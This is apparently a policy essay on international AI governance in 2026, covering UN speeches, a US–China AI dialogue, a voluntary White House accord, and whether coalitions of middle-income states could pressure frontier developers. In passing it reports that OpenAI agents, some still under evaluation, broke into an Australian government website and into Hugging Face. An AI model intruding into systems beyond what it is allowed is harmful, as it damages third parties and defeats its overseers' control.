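The disputes over Grok and Meta concerned products sold to the public. In September 2026 the discussion at the UN and in Washington turned to the most capable systems, and middle-income governments took part mainly through speeches.

Lula told the General Assembly that a handful of "tecno-oligarcas" were running a race without ethical brakes and disregarding the UN and its scientific panel. He said that leaving large technology companies and AI unregulated would be an unforgivable omission. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned that poorly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere".

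On 23 September France convened a Security Council meeting on AI. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned of technological exclusion and supported China's initiative for AI cooperation, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a low-income country, said that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in shaping.

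The developers agreed with some of this. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for common standards for testing models and international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Bengio went further and urged governments to adopt binding rules. He called the race between companies "the product of choices", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

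The United States refused, as it had in Delhi. Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI the day before the meeting, and Kratsios asked the Council to share good practice instead, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

The agreements that followed were made in Washington. Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, and the two leaders later dined with technology executives, including Altman and Musk. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

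On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves.

In November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said that Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting included this.

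China is a middle-income country, but it took part in the talks because it has frontier developers. There is no sign that pressure from other middle-income states produced either agreement. In July, participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the September Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on a specific issue. The two countries did cooperate, but they did so outside the Assembly.

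Countries that took no part may still benefit. A prompt warning between Washington and Beijing could prevent a crisis that would harm everyone, and an outside audit could make a model sold in Nairobi safer. But the channel is for warnings between the two governments. Australia's prime minister said on the day of the Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had got into one of his government's websites in June. A middle-income state in the same position would have no right to a warning through the new channel. And if the two powers agree on how to test models, other governments may later have to rely on tests they had no chance to comment on.

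Nuclear weapons give Pakistan and India some leverage. Because both countries have them, an understanding between Trump and Xi cannot keep all nuclear decisions in human hands, and other states need a commitment from Pakistan as well as from the great powers. Pakistan's ambassador told the Security Council on 24 November that such decisions must remain under human control, according to Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). Hardly any other middle-income country has anything comparable to offer in talks on frontier AI.

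### Whether a coalition could bind frontier developers

States that are too weak to influence a developer separately might do so together. In Delhi, Bella Wilkinson suggested appealing to countries' wish for sovereignty and strategic autonomy, and said that the benefits of acting together would have to "massively outweigh" what each could achieve alone (Digital Watch). The argument that such a coalition could make frontier developers follow a safety rule has five premises:

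1. Developers want something that the members control, above all future customers.
2. The members can make access to it depend on following the rule.
3. Losing that access would cost developers more than complying.
4. The members would stay together, even if someone offered them more to leave.
5. The developers' home governments would let them comply.

The first two are reasonable, as the Grok and Meta cases show for single countries. The third depends on the rule. The table continues the earlier example, in which each country is worth $50 million a year to the developer. It shows how many countries must make the same threat for the expected loss to equal or exceed the cost of complying.

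| Cost of the rule to the developer | Countries needed if the chance of exclusion is 40% | Countries needed if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million, for a filter | 1 | 1 |
| $50 million, for tests in many languages | 3 | 5 |
| $500 million, for a delayed model | 25 | 50 |

Real markets differ in size, so India might count for as much as a dozen smaller countries. The table still shows how much the coalition's leverage depends on trust between its members. If developers think the coalition is half as likely to act, it needs twice as many members to have the same effect.

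#### Free-riding

A state free-rides if it benefits from the coalition's work without sharing the burden. Suppose 25 countries persuade a developer to delay a dangerous model until it has better safeguards. Every other country is safer too, without having risked losing the developer's services. Each member could therefore do better by leaving, as long as the others stayed.

Local remedies do not have this problem, because outsiders get no benefit when a company adds a filter only in the countries that demand it. A coalition is therefore likely to hold together best on issues such as test results for its members' languages, and least well on the pace of frontier development, which affects everyone.

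Members can reduce free-riding by agreeing that no one's obligations begin until states with, say, a third of the developer's users have joined. No state then has to act alone, and a large country knows the plan may fail without it. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with non-members. An AI coalition could similarly share its test results and lower prices only with members.

#### Rival offers from Washington and Beijing

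Competition between the two AI powers gives a middle-income state another supplier. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. A government that can credibly switch will get a better price and perhaps firmer guarantees of access.

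A coalition is less likely to get safer models this way. Delangue's company chose the Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. If a coalition excluded an American developer for refusing a safety rule, a Chinese competitor could take its customers, unless the rule applied to both. Even if it did, the American or Chinese government could offer one member cheap chips or a training centre in return for an exemption. The offer might be worth more to that member than its share of the common benefit, and with 25 members to approach, each government would have many chances to find one that would accept.

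Threats can divide a coalition too. When Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods in July 2025, he cited Brazilian court orders against American social media companies as one reason. Lula told the Assembly in September 2026 that giving in to tariffs used for "coerção e chantagem" (coercion and blackmail) has harmful consequences. Brazil is large enough to hold out for some time, but a small country that exports mostly to the United States may not be.

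#### Governing companies that are based elsewhere

Scholars disagree about how much power states still have over AI. Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states remain the decisive actors in setting agendas and in negotiating and carrying out international commitments. Chesterman replies, in effect, that these commitments rarely reach the decisions that matter most. Private firms in a few countries decide what to build, how quickly, with which safeguards and when to release it.

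The two accounts are compatible, because Natorski describes non-binding agreements between states. They also point to a difference between states that host developers and states that do not. The US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, and an executive order that June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Indonesia or Brazil can keep a finished model off its market, but it has no authority over the laboratory where the developer trains the next one.

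Some of the most serious dangers arise in the developer's laboratory. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so no customer could have prevented the attack by refusing to buy them. If such agents break into computers in another country, that country can open a criminal investigation, but the evidence and the people responsible are abroad.

A coalition of middle-income states could realistically require test results, incident reports and contract terms for products sold in its members' markets. To reach unreleased models, it would need the United States and China to put duties into their own laws, and the Trump administration has so far refused to do so. The members could use their markets to seek a smaller concession, such as a place for other countries in the new incident channel. Their next good opportunity may be the G20 in 2027. India, Brazil, Indonesia,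 Mexico and Türkiye are members alongside both powers, and Britain has promised to put AI at the centre of its presidency.
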